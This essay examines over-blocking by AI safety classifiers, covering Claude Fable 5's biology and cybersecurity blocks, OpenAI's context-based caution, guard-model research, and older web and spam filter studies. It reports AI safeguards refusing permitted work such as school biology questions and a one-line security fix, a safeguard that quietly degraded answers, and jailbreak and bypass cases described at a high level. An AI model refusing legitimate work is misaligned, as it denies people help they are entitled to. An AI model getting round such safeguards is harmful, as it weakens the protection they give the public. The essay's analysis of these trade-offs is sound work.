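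When the researchers added two more types of attack and retrained the last version, it flagged every ordinary conversation at a threshold of 0.476. At 0.492 it flagged none and still caught every harmful conversation in the artificial test. They recommend 0.492 for actual use, but they chose it by looking at the same 1,000 conversations that produced the 0% false-positive rate, so that rate is partly a result of the choice. If real traffic differed even slightly from the sample, the classifier could flag large numbers of harmless chats.

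The sample was also easier than real traffic because the researchers had removed conversations containing unsafe keywords. That filtering would tend to exclude users like a nurse asking about overdoses or an engineer asking about an exploit, who are most at risk of a false alarm.

Attacks written by people were harder to catch. With a threshold set on the artificial data, the first network caught only 20.7% of them and flagged 1.8% of ordinary chats. Qwen3Guard, which read each full transcript, separated the attacks from ordinary chats almost perfectly, with a score of 0.997. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695. The hand-designed signals take less compute and are easier to explain to an auditor, but a good language model that reads the whole conversation seems to be more accurate.

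### Shortening the transcript

Reading the whole conversation takes more computation as it grows. If each turn adds 200 tokens and a guard rereads the conversation after every turn, it will have read 42,000 tokens after 20 turns, although the conversation contains only 4,000. Saving earlier calculations avoids much of that work. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, tried the simpler method of discarding the chat model's answers and giving the guard only a list of the user's messages.

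This cut the average conversation from 3,231 tokens to 173 and raised the recall of a retrained Qwen3Guard from 54.9% to 93.8% on a collection of multi-turn attacks. But Llama Guard's recall fell from 75.1% to less than 25%, and that of NVIDIA's Nemotron guard fell from 99.0% to 87.8% at best. Even Qwen3Guard's improvement depended on starting each line with a hyphen. When Kim numbered the lines instead, its recall was 33.6%. Line formatting shouldn't matter this much to a guard that has learned to recognize attacks, so the 93.8% may not carry over to other conversations.

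Kim measured false positives on just 93 harmless chats, and only for Llama Guard, which wrongly flagged one or two of them, depending on the format. The Qwen3Guard result has no matching false-positive rate, so some of its higher recall could come from flagging more chats of every kind. Dropping the answers also removes the evidence of whether the chat model refused, gave general advice or started to help with something dangerous, and that evidence is what makes an exchange classifier useful.

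### Weighing two explanations

A user's growing interest in a dangerous subject can have an innocent explanation. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model to consider that possibility before each answer. Their system, *TRACE*, shares its name with the unrelated comparison of 18 guards. The system looks for signs of manipulation in the conversation, writes down the best harmless and the best hostile interpretation of what the user wants, and scores each. It then answers fully, answers cautiously or refuses. A cautious answer limits the harm of a mistake, much as a fallback does.

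The training data included 600 conversations that moved step by step toward a sensitive but harmless question. Without such examples, a model could learn to treat any gradual approach to a sensitive subject as an attack. In tests, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% for the same model without the defense. The model also fully complied with 93.3% of the prompts in over-refusal tests, which were chosen to be difficult.

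One weakness is that the signs of manipulation include claims of authority and academic reasons for asking, which professors use as well as attackers. Campbell and colleagues found that chat models refused defenders more often when the defenders explained their role, and a system that looks for such explanations could make the same mistake. Writing down the harmless interpretation should help, provided the model gives it real weight.

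### When earlier chats affect later answers

In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI argued that a message can seem harmless by itself and still belong to a worrying pattern, either within a long conversation or across several. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), it described updates for noticing such patterns, including short "safety summaries" of earlier chats, which the company keeps for a limited time.

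On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that OpenAI may temporarily pause accounts after several such chats.

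There is a good case for letting classifiers use earlier chats. Someone who spends a week describing their anger at a former employer and then asks about the building's security is more worrying than someone who only asks about the security. A classifier that reads each chat separately couldn't tell them apart. Giving a more cautious answer is also milder than closing the account or calling the police. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

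Other parts of the plan deliberately apply regardless of context. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons, even if nothing in their chats suggests violence. The first limit will therefore affect even a historian with a spotless record, and the second will affect adults whom OpenAI's age prediction mistakes for teenagers. Those adults can correct the mistake by confirming their age, which is easier than confirming that a violent conversation was about a novel.

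### One mistake, many answers

When a service takes recent chats into account, one wrong flag can affect many later chats. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless chat in 1,000 for violence, and each flag makes the service more cautious for the next 30 chats. About 3% of harmless chats would then get extra caution by mistake, thirty times the classifier's error rate. Many of those chats would be about recipes or homework, and the answers would be no worse. But a user who asked about medicines or locks might get a worse answer without knowing why.

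Mistakes also won't be spread evenly across users. Suppose the service pauses an account after three flags in 100 chats. A typical user, whose chats are wrongly flagged one time in 1,000, has about a one in 6,500 chance of reaching three wrong flags. A crime novelist whose chats are wrongly flagged 5% of the time has an 88% chance. Requiring several flags protects people from random errors, but it does little for someone whose ordinary work repeatedly triggers the same error.

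Early mistakes could also lead to later ones, as with Gmail's sender scores. If a summary records that a user asked about poisons but leaves out that they were plotting a detective story, an ambiguous question the next day looks more suspicious. Keeping the full conversation would preserve that evidence, but it would also store more of what people say about their health, families and fears. A short summary that expires protects privacy better but makes errors harder to correct. When people share an account, one person's chats can also change the answers another gets.

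Mishra and colleagues suggest two safeguards that would help here. The first is to respond in stages, starting with a question about what the user wants and ending the session only if the risk persists. The second is to record which signals, and roughly which parts of the conversation, raised the score, without revealing the exact thresholds to attackers. A reviewer could then see that the violent content came from chapter three of a novel and clear the flag before it affected the next chat.

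## Claude Fable 5 and the choice to block harmless requests

Spam filter developers treated a wrongly blocked message as a mistake. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it deliberately set the model's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that the public could use the model without getting its full abilities in hacking and biology. Anthropic has since narrowed the blocks considerably, though much less for people who work in those two fields. There is a good case for blocking harmless requests where Fable could do something dangerous that no other model can, but a poor one where a weaker model would give the same answer.

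### The launch

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a less restricted version that Anthropic gave to a small group of security organizations. Anthropic announced that Fable's classifiers would screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). If a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead.

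Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, partly because it worried about well-resourced groups and partly because its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialized protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although nobody had trained them for the task. The skill helps in designing gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus until it could build a narrower classifier.

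Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. This figure is hard to compare with the refusal rates of earlier classifiers, because a session can contain many requests. Suppose a session has 20 requests and the fifth one triggers a fallback. The classifier has blocked only one request, but Opus answers the last 16, because the conversation stays with Opus after the switch.

According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Opus writes the whole answer if the classifier fires before any text has appeared. If it fires partway through, Fable's text stays and Opus continues from there. Developers using Fable in their own software had to ask for the fallback with every request, or a blocked request came back as a refusal. At launch, Anthropic didn't yet charge for requests it blocked before text appeared.

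Anthropic promised to tell users whenever one of these classifiers switched their model, but another safeguard, covering work on building advanced language models, gave no notice. Anthropic described it in the system card, a long technical report on the model's tests and risks, but not in the launch announcement. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this the damaging part of the safety story, but found the visible filters frustrating but "intellectually consistent". The distinction is sensible because someone who sees a notice can reword the request or complain, while someone who unknowingly gets a worse answer may conclude that their idea doesn't work. Anthropic apologized, and its current help page lists this kind of work among the requests that visibly fall back to another model.

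### 120 exam questions

On June 11, a little-known author tested how far the biology block reached. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a script that took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The script sent them to Fable one at a time through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asked for only the letter of the answer. Fable's classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions sent the same way, so Fable's safeguards almost certainly caused the blocks.

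| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes, and another was about how many phases can be at equilibrium in a mixture of three components. Neither answer seems likely to help anyone make a weapon.

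The author called the result a "mis-fire", but Anthropic later wrote that it had blocked almost all biology on purpose. The results on the 15 school questions therefore reflect the policy more than the classifier's accuracy. The author also emphasized that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but with samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

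The test is also limited to one day, and Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time without changing the model. The samples are small. All 15 school biology questions were blocked, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 82%, and none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics was, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%. The overall figure of 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects, since a test with only biology questions would have given 100% and one with only mathematics 0%. Still, the difference between school biology and mathematics is far too large to be luck, so an average of under 5% of sessions is a poor guide to a biology student's experience.

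When Fable's classifiers fired, the script also received an error message instead of help from Opus, saying that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. The author warned that one such error could halt a job in which several AI agents work together.

### A bypass that weaker models could match

The next day, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut both models off for everyone. It reopened Fable to the public on July 1.

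The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

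Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier against the technique. The classifier stopped it in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how much more often, so outsiders can't compare the added protection with the increase in false positives.

### Fewer blocks from August to November

Anthropic reported on August 7 that a retrained biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users could ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

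The 85% drop also suggests that most of the biology blocks at launch were unjustified under the August rules. For every 100 biology requests the old classifier blocked, the new one blocks 15. If the new one misses little that it should catch, at most about 15 of the original 100 blocks were justified under those rules. Even those 15 include some harmless requests, because the August rules still block legitimate virologists. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for recall.

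In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. It also said Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity classifiers. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Some of the rest may only have reversed the increase that followed the Amazon report, because Anthropic compared the new safeguards with the previous ones on Fable 5.

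Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable keeps its strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and organizations with beneficial projects can apply for Mythos instead. Anthropic's help page still advises against using any Fable model for professional biology. It says Fable can help with routine security tasks, but users "should expect high fallback rates". Security is also missing from the page's list of categories with the lowest false-positive rates, so the cybersecurity classifiers probably now make more mistakes than the biology ones.

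### A threshold of one in 10,000

Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it blocks on purpose a "safety margin". A request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through, and Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Claude model. The break-even rule for spam shows why a company might want this. If missing one harmful request is as bad as wrongly blocking 9,999 harmless ones, then λ is 1/9,999 and the service should block any request with more than a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Among 10,000 requests that each have a 0.02% chance, about two are harmful and 9,998 are harmless. Letting them all through is as bad as 2 × 9,999 = 19,998 wrong blocks, while blocking them all causes 9,998, so blocking is the better choice even though almost every block is wrong.

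A margin also helps against jailbreaks. If a classifier gives an attack a danger score of 0.9 and blocks anything above 0.8, a disguise that lowers the score to 0.6 gets the attack through. If the classifier instead blocks everything above 0.4, the same disguise fails, but so does every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.8. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks are narrow and work only for requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do harm. Similarly, Lowd and Meek found that an email filter was easier to fool when it required more evidence before blocking.

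Third, Anthropic says that waiting for a precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. The earlier release was a real benefit, but mostly not to the people whose harmless biology requests were blocked.

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends heavily on a guess about how much worse a miss is than a wrong block. If a miss were as bad as ten million wrong blocks, the service should block any request with more than about a one in ten million chance of harm, which might include many questions about cooking. Small probabilities are also hard to measure. To be reasonably confident that fewer than one in 10,000 requests of some kind are harmful, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 of them without finding a harmful one, and they would often have to guess the user's intentions.

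Fallback makes a wrong block less harmful, as a junk folder does for email. If getting an answer from Opus is a tenth as bad for an honest user as getting no answer, a miss is as bad as 99,990 wrong blocks, and the threshold falls to about 0.001%. A company that follows the rule will block more harmless requests than it would without fallback. The total harm to honest users may still be lower, but only if Opus's answers are good enough for the people who get them.

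### If another model would give the same answer

A block prevents only the harm that the attacker couldn't do with another model, including the one that answers after a fallback. A better rule is therefore to block a request with probability p of being harmful if

p × (harm if Fable answers − harm if it doesn't) > (1 − p) × (loss to an honest user).

The table shows how much this can matter. The first row is the case above.

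| How much of the harmful help other models can give | What a blocked user gets | A miss, measured in wrong blocks | Block above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A refusal | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| None | An answer from a weaker model | 99,990 | 0.001% |
| 99% | A refusal | About 100 | About 1% |
| All of it | Either | 0 | Never |

In a post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic wrote that if many widely available models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable find and fix it too. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks applies the same principle. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and depends on how much new ability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. A jailbreak that gives no new ability scores 0 regardless of the other three factors. The post's example is a jailbreak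 that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could have found the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

By that standard, the Amazon technique should also score 0 or close to it, since even Haiku could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic still accepted more false positives to block it. One defense is that someone who gets into the safety margin might later get further. Another is that Fable was offline at the time, and Anthropic presents the new classifier as part of how it resolved the government's order. Having no Fable is much worse than a few extra interruptions while debugging. That justifies the decision for a company in Anthropic's position, but it doesn't show that blocking those requests made anyone safer.

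When Fable is far ahead of other models, blocking a request prevents more harm, but an honest user who is wrongly blocked also loses more. When it isn't ahead, a block prevents little harm and is mostly an annoyance. A student whose giraffe question goes to Opus loses almost nothing, because Opus can answer it. A drug designer may lose a great deal. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 made parts of protein design about ten times faster for the company's own experts.

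### Who loses more, attackers or defenders?

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The table shows how it meant to treat them in the summer of 2026, before Fable 5.1.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized break-in attempts), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
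| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic puts an activity in the first category if it helps attackers far more than defenders, though the company concedes that defenders also use some of these techniques. It also concedes that whether work in the second category is good or bad depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, which a classifier usually can't determine. Even the distinction between studying malware and debugging it may depend on what the user plans to do next.

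In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer techtipsy complains that safeguards blocked his defensive security work. He had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was responsible for. It found a flaw that needed only a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. He also complained that Claude wouldn't help him check whether attackers could adapt published exploit code to use against his systems. He then turned to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the fix.

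Fixing a known flaw is on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so if his account is accurate, the first block was a false positive. The second request was close to exploit writing, which Anthropic blocks deliberately. But his experience shows that defenders sometimes need to do what attackers do, because testing an exploit is a good way to find out whether a flaw matters.

His main argument was that the restrictions affect only honest people, because criminals don't ask for permission and use open models with the safeguards removed. This is persuasive for anything those models can do well, including his own repair, but weaker for the most advanced attacks, where Fable's extra ability could matter. There is some evidence that the safeguards keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic reported at launch that an outside partner had sent Fable harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly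 known jailbreak techniques, and that Fable complied with none. More than 1,000 hours of paid testing also failed to find a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks, although the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short trial.

For ordinary security work, defenders probably lose more from the blocking than attackers do, because attackers are freer to use something else. For the hardest work, both lose, and which side loses more depends on the task. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers from finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities, and it opened Fable 5.1 to such work in September. It still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing, and searching for flaws in compiled programs when the source code isn't available.

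A classifier can also block defenders because of a file or web page that someone else wrote, for instance if Claude opens a security notice containing attack code while updating a software library. A mail filter, by contrast, judges a message by its own sender and text. In chat, someone could plant alarming text on a web page to make other people's requests fail.

### Checking the user instead of the request

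If permission separates a penetration test from a break-in, it makes sense to check who is asking. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that content-based filters suit biology especially badly, because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do. They propose checks like those banks use against money laundering, with research institutions vouching for their scientists. They were writing mainly about protein-design software, but the same difficulty applies to a chat model that helps with such designs.

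Anthropic has two programs of this kind. The Cyber Verification Program gives approved defenders versions of Claude with fewer security restrictions. It began with Opus and Sonnet models, and the November announcement says organizations can now apply through it for Mythos. The Life Sciences Verification Program offers approved researchers Mythos with looser biology safeguards but keeps the other safeguards on. In September, only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. The cyber program doesn't include Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's help page.

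Anthropic also uses account trust signals to reduce false positives, and these could help people who never apply to a program. But the same page doesn't name the signals, so users can't tell what would improve their standing or whether earlier false positives have damaged it.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower. It is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, so a student or an independent scientist would have no obvious way to get access. OpenAI reviews each institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

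These programs do roughly what mail authentication did for email, except that the owner of a mail domain can publish the necessary records without anyone's approval, while a security engineer needs Anthropic's. The engineer behind techtipsy objected to waiting several business days for an answer, handing over an identity card or passport, and possibly being turned down anyway. These are small burdens for a bank with a compliance department, but the wait alone may make the program useless to someone with an urgent flaw to fix on a Friday afternoon.

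Verification doesn't prove that each request is harmless, just as a signed email can still be spam. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. The researchers had disguised the purpose of their work, and a single biology request can look legitimate even if it is part of a dangerous project. This supports Anthropic's caution about single requests and shows that an approved organization can have users the provider knows little about, just as a reputable email service can have spammers among its customers.

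Providers therefore still need to look for misuse after the fact. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude receives a short instruction after each answer and judges whether the conversation was potentially harmful. Claude also names the kind of harm, assigns a priority for human review and explains its reasons in one sentence. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% figures only approximate true recall, because the stronger classifier also makes mistakes.

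A 1% false-positive rate is far too high for a classifier that blocks requests, because it would stop 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. The same rate is much easier to accept when a flag only sends a conversation to review. Zhang and colleagues report that this method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. If later review can stop a hacking campaign that takes hundreds of requests, each missed request does less harm, and Anthropic can use a smaller safety margin. Review is much less useful when a single answer could be catastrophic, because the user already has the answer by the time anyone reviews it.

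Review requires the company to keep conversations for a while, which is a drawback for businesses with trade secrets. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for all traffic to its Mythos-class models. It promised not to train new models on the data, and said the data would help it find false positives as well as attacks. In September it let some business customers use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic storing their data. This exemption would last until Anthropic finished a system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud servers, where the customer's staff would normally do any human review. The engineer complained that applicants to the cyber program give up such exemptions. Anthropic's help page says Opus 5 is "compatible with Zero Data Retention", but it doesn't make clear whether this applies to the version with fewer cyber restrictions.

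## Counting the harm to legitimate users

Counting the messages a filter blocks is easier than finding out how many of them were legitimate, who sent them and how the block harmed those people. Researchers began measuring this with web pages and email, which they could collect and label themselves. Most of their methods also work for chat, but an average over all traffic can look excellent even when the filter blocks a small group of users nearly every week.

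### Health pages behind a pornography filter

In 2000, the US Congress required schools and libraries that wanted certain federal funds to install pornography filters. In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002) measured how much health information these filters also blocked. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organization now called KFF, published the findings as *See No Evil* (2002).

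The researchers imitated a teenager searching the web. They ran 24 searches for health information and six for pornography, and classified the results, which included 2,467 health pages and 516 pornographic ones. They then tested seven filters at two or three settings each.

| Setting | Health pages blocked | Pornography blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
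| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

Moving from the least restrictive setting to the moderate one would block about 89 more health pages and 15 more pornographic ones, or about six health pages for each pornographic page. Moving from there to the strictest setting would block another 469 health pages and only about five more pornographic ones, or roughly 90 to one (the ratio is imprecise because the percentages are rounded). The strictest setting makes sense for a school only if it thinks missing one pornographic page is at least as bad as losing about 90 health pages.

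The choice of setting mattered much more than the choice of product. At the least restrictive setting, the best product blocked 0.6% of health pages and the worst blocked 2.3%. Government Technology called the study a surprising lift for filter makers and quoted the foundation's Victoria Rideout, one of the researchers, who said that "a little filtering is probably OK". But the reassuring 1.4% figure came from the least restrictive setting, and a survey of 20 school districts and library systems found only one school that used that setting, according to InternetNews' *Study: Net Filtering Blocks Useful Content*.

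It also hid a large difference between subjects. Even at that setting, the filters blocked about 10% of the health pages found through some searches about sexuality, such as "condoms" or "gay". Teenagers would rarely have noticed the filter when looking up diabetes but could have run into it quickly if they had questions about contraception.

Richardson and colleagues could measure both kinds of error because they knew what every page contained. But they counted pages rather than people. A blocked page does little harm if the next search result has the same information, but a lot of harm if a teenager gives up searching.

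### Replaying the mail in order

Email tests also had to account for spam changing over time. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) describes a shared test of 53 filters from 17 organizations on 318,482 messages. The test was part of TREC, a series of public evaluations of search and filtering technology.

The test software gave each filter one message at a time, in chronological order. The filter returned a verdict and a score, then received the correct answer and could learn from it before the next message. This prevented a filter from training on December's spam before being tested on November's. But real users don't correct every message immediately. The organizers kept this "immediate feedback" method as their baseline in 2006 (Cormack, *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, 2007). By 2007, they were simulating four kinds of feedback (Cormack, *TREC 2007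 Spam Track Overview*, 2007).

TREC reported both error rates for every filter. It also used the filters' scores to calculate how much spam each one would miss if its threshold were set to block 0.1% of legitimate mail.

| Filter | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed | Spam missed at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogofilter | 0.01% | 10.47% | 3.4% |
| Bratko's compression filter | 0.23% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
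| SpamBayes | 0.26% | 4.10% | 6.9% |
| CRM114 | 2.56% | 0.15% | 2.6% |

Bogofilter and CRM114 look like opposites in the middle columns, but most of that difference came from their thresholds. At the same false-positive rate, they missed similar amounts of spam. Comparisons of chat classifiers are misleading in the same way when they report each classifier's errors at only one threshold.

Cormack also warned against assuming a verdict was right because nobody complained, and against removing messages that are hard to classify, since both make a filter look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues similarly removed chat conversations containing unsafe keywords before measuring false alarms.

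TREC also tested filters on private mail without releasing it. Three of its four collections each held all the mail one person had received over some period, and the owners ran the submitted filters themselves. (The fourth collection, which was public, combined email from Enron with spam that the organizers had altered to look as if it had gone to the same people.) A chat company could likewise run outsiders' tests on its users' conversations without sharing the conversations. The outsiders would still have to trust the company to choose and label them fairly.

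### Campaign mail in accounts that belonged to nobody

Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, tested filters they couldn't run themselves. They opened 102 accounts at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and signed them all up for mail from 236 candidates in the 2020 US elections. The accounts received 318,108 emails over five months.

In accounts that the researchers left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones as spam. Outlook marked 75.4% of Republican emails and 95.8% of Democratic ones. Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails. Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) described Gmail as more than 50% more likely to mark a Republican email as spam, which confuses percentages with percentage points. Gmail was about eight times as likely to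 mark a Republican email as spam as a Democratic one.

The parties might have written different kinds of email, so the researchers used propensity score matching to compare similar ones. A statistical model estimated how likely each email was to come from a given party, based on features such as length, links, images and capital letters. The researchers then paired Republican and Democratic emails with nearly equal scores, which made the two groups similar on average. They repeated this for the emails' topics. Gmail's gap shrank in some comparisons but stayed above 40 percentage points.

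In reply to a Republican complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), Google (2022) objected that the study hadn't examined the senders' domains, internet addresses or authentication, and said that Gmail relies heavily on users' reports. The objection is serious because Gmail looked first at a sender's record and used the text mainly for unclear cases. Iqbal and colleagues had considered the mail servers, but left them out of the matching because both parties used large marketing companies. But only two of the main companies served both parties. The researchers also acknowledged that the filters might have learned from voters who marked campaign mail as spam.

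Corrections by users made a big difference at Gmail. In four accounts, the researchers repeatedly moved campaign mail from the spam folder to the inbox. Gmail then marked only 5.34% of Republican emails and no Democratic ones as spam. The same corrections barely changed Outlook's behavior, and reading the emails had little effect at any of the three services. Yahoo didn't reply to Axios, and Microsoft said that its filter sometimes catches wanted mail by accident and that users can create exemptions.

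The FEC dismissed the complaint because it accepted that Google filters spam for commercial reasons (The Hill, *FEC dismisses GOP complaint that Gmail spam filters favored Democrats*). In August 2026, Google introduced a program that makes it easier for campaigns to get past Gmail's filter (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Participants must be registered with an election authority (Campaigns & Elections, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*).

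The study shows that the services treated the parties' mail very differently, but not how many of the blocks were mistakes. The accounts had signed up for every email, but no real person used them, so there was no one to judge which emails were wanted. If subscribers found 60% of one party's emails unwelcome and 30% of the other's, even a perfect filter would block the two at different rates. Similarly, when one group of chat users gets more refusals than another, the difference alone doesn't show how many of the refusals were mistakes.

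### Six ways to count wrong blocks in chat

Testing a classifier on real conversations exposes it to material that test writers rarely think of, such as pasted server logs and half-finished novels. But wrong blocks are rare, so the sample has to be large. Measuring a rate of 0.05% to within about a fifth takes roughly 100 wrong blocks, and therefore about 200,000 requests. If one request in 1,000 comes from a microbiologist, only about 200 of those 200,000 will come from microbiologists. Public collections of conversations may also leave out the most sensitive ones, because people don't want to share them.

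A silent trial avoids the size problem by running the classifier on live traffic without blocking anything, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The conversation continues normally, so reviewers can see what the user did next. Someone who asks how a toxin works and then asks for ten practice questions is probably a student, but a block would have ended the conversation before the second request. A silent trial can't show how people react to blocks, though, and it misses the questions that users have already learned not to ask.

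Matched prompts are better for finding the cause of a mistake. Researchers change one detail, such as the user's stated job, and keep the rest the same. Suppose they test 1,000 harmless requests with and without the words "I'm a nurse". The classifier blocks both versions of 40 requests, only the nurse version of 30, and only the plain version of 10, so it blocks 7% of the nurse versions and 5% of the plain ones. The evidence that the words matter comes only from the 30 and 10 requests where the verdicts differ, and a split that uneven is very unlikely to be chance. But like XSTest, such a test can't measure how often people send these requests.

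Test writers can only check for mistakes they think of. Reviewers can find others by using software to cluster blocked conversations, or group them by subject, and then reading a few from each group. Suppose 120 of 500 wrongly blocked conversations involve drug doses for animals. To judge how serious this is, the reviewers also need to count the questions on that subject that got through. The classifier blocked 30% of these questions if users asked 400 in total, but only 0.3% if they asked 40,000. Clustering can miss people whose work is so unusual that their conversations don't form a group.

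Appeals can supply facts the classifier lacked, such as the user's job. Bursztein recommends appeals and warnings to limit the damage from a classifier's mistakes. Appeals undercount those mistakes, as requests to unblock email did in the UK Parliament, because many people won't bother to make one. Attackers may also appeal, so a provider can't count every appeal as a false positive.

None of these methods measures how a block affected the person. To find out, researchers would have to follow nurses, novelists or security engineers through their ordinary work and record whether a block took up two minutes or ended a project. Such studies are small, and people with a grievance may be more likely to volunteer. But this is the only one of the six methods that could include people who stopped using the service altogether.

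### Two hundred exchanges

A rate per exchange can sound negligible to someone who uses a chat model every day. If each exchange has an independent chance r of a wrong block, the chance of at least one in n exchanges is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With 200 exchanges and r at 0.05%, this comes to about 10%. At 0.38%, it is about 53%. (Both are Anthropic's refusal rates on live traffic, which include some correct blocks.)

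The formula assumes everyone faces the same risk, but a classifier for biological weapons will rarely block someone who asks only about recipes. Suppose 1,000 people have 200 exchanges each, and the service wrongly blocks 100 of the 200,000 exchanges. Now suppose 80 of those blocks affect 20 people whose work involves a blocked topic.

| Users | Wrong blocks | Rate per exchange | Chance of at least one wrong block |
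|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, if everyone has the same risk | 100 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 20 people working near a blocked topic | 80 | 2% | 98% |
| The other 980 | 20 | 0.01% | 2% |

The average is 0.05% in both cases. When the blocks are concentrated, fewer people have one, about 39 instead of 95. But the 20 specialists average four each, and almost all of them have at least one. A company that reported only the share of users with a wrong block would make the concentrated case look better.

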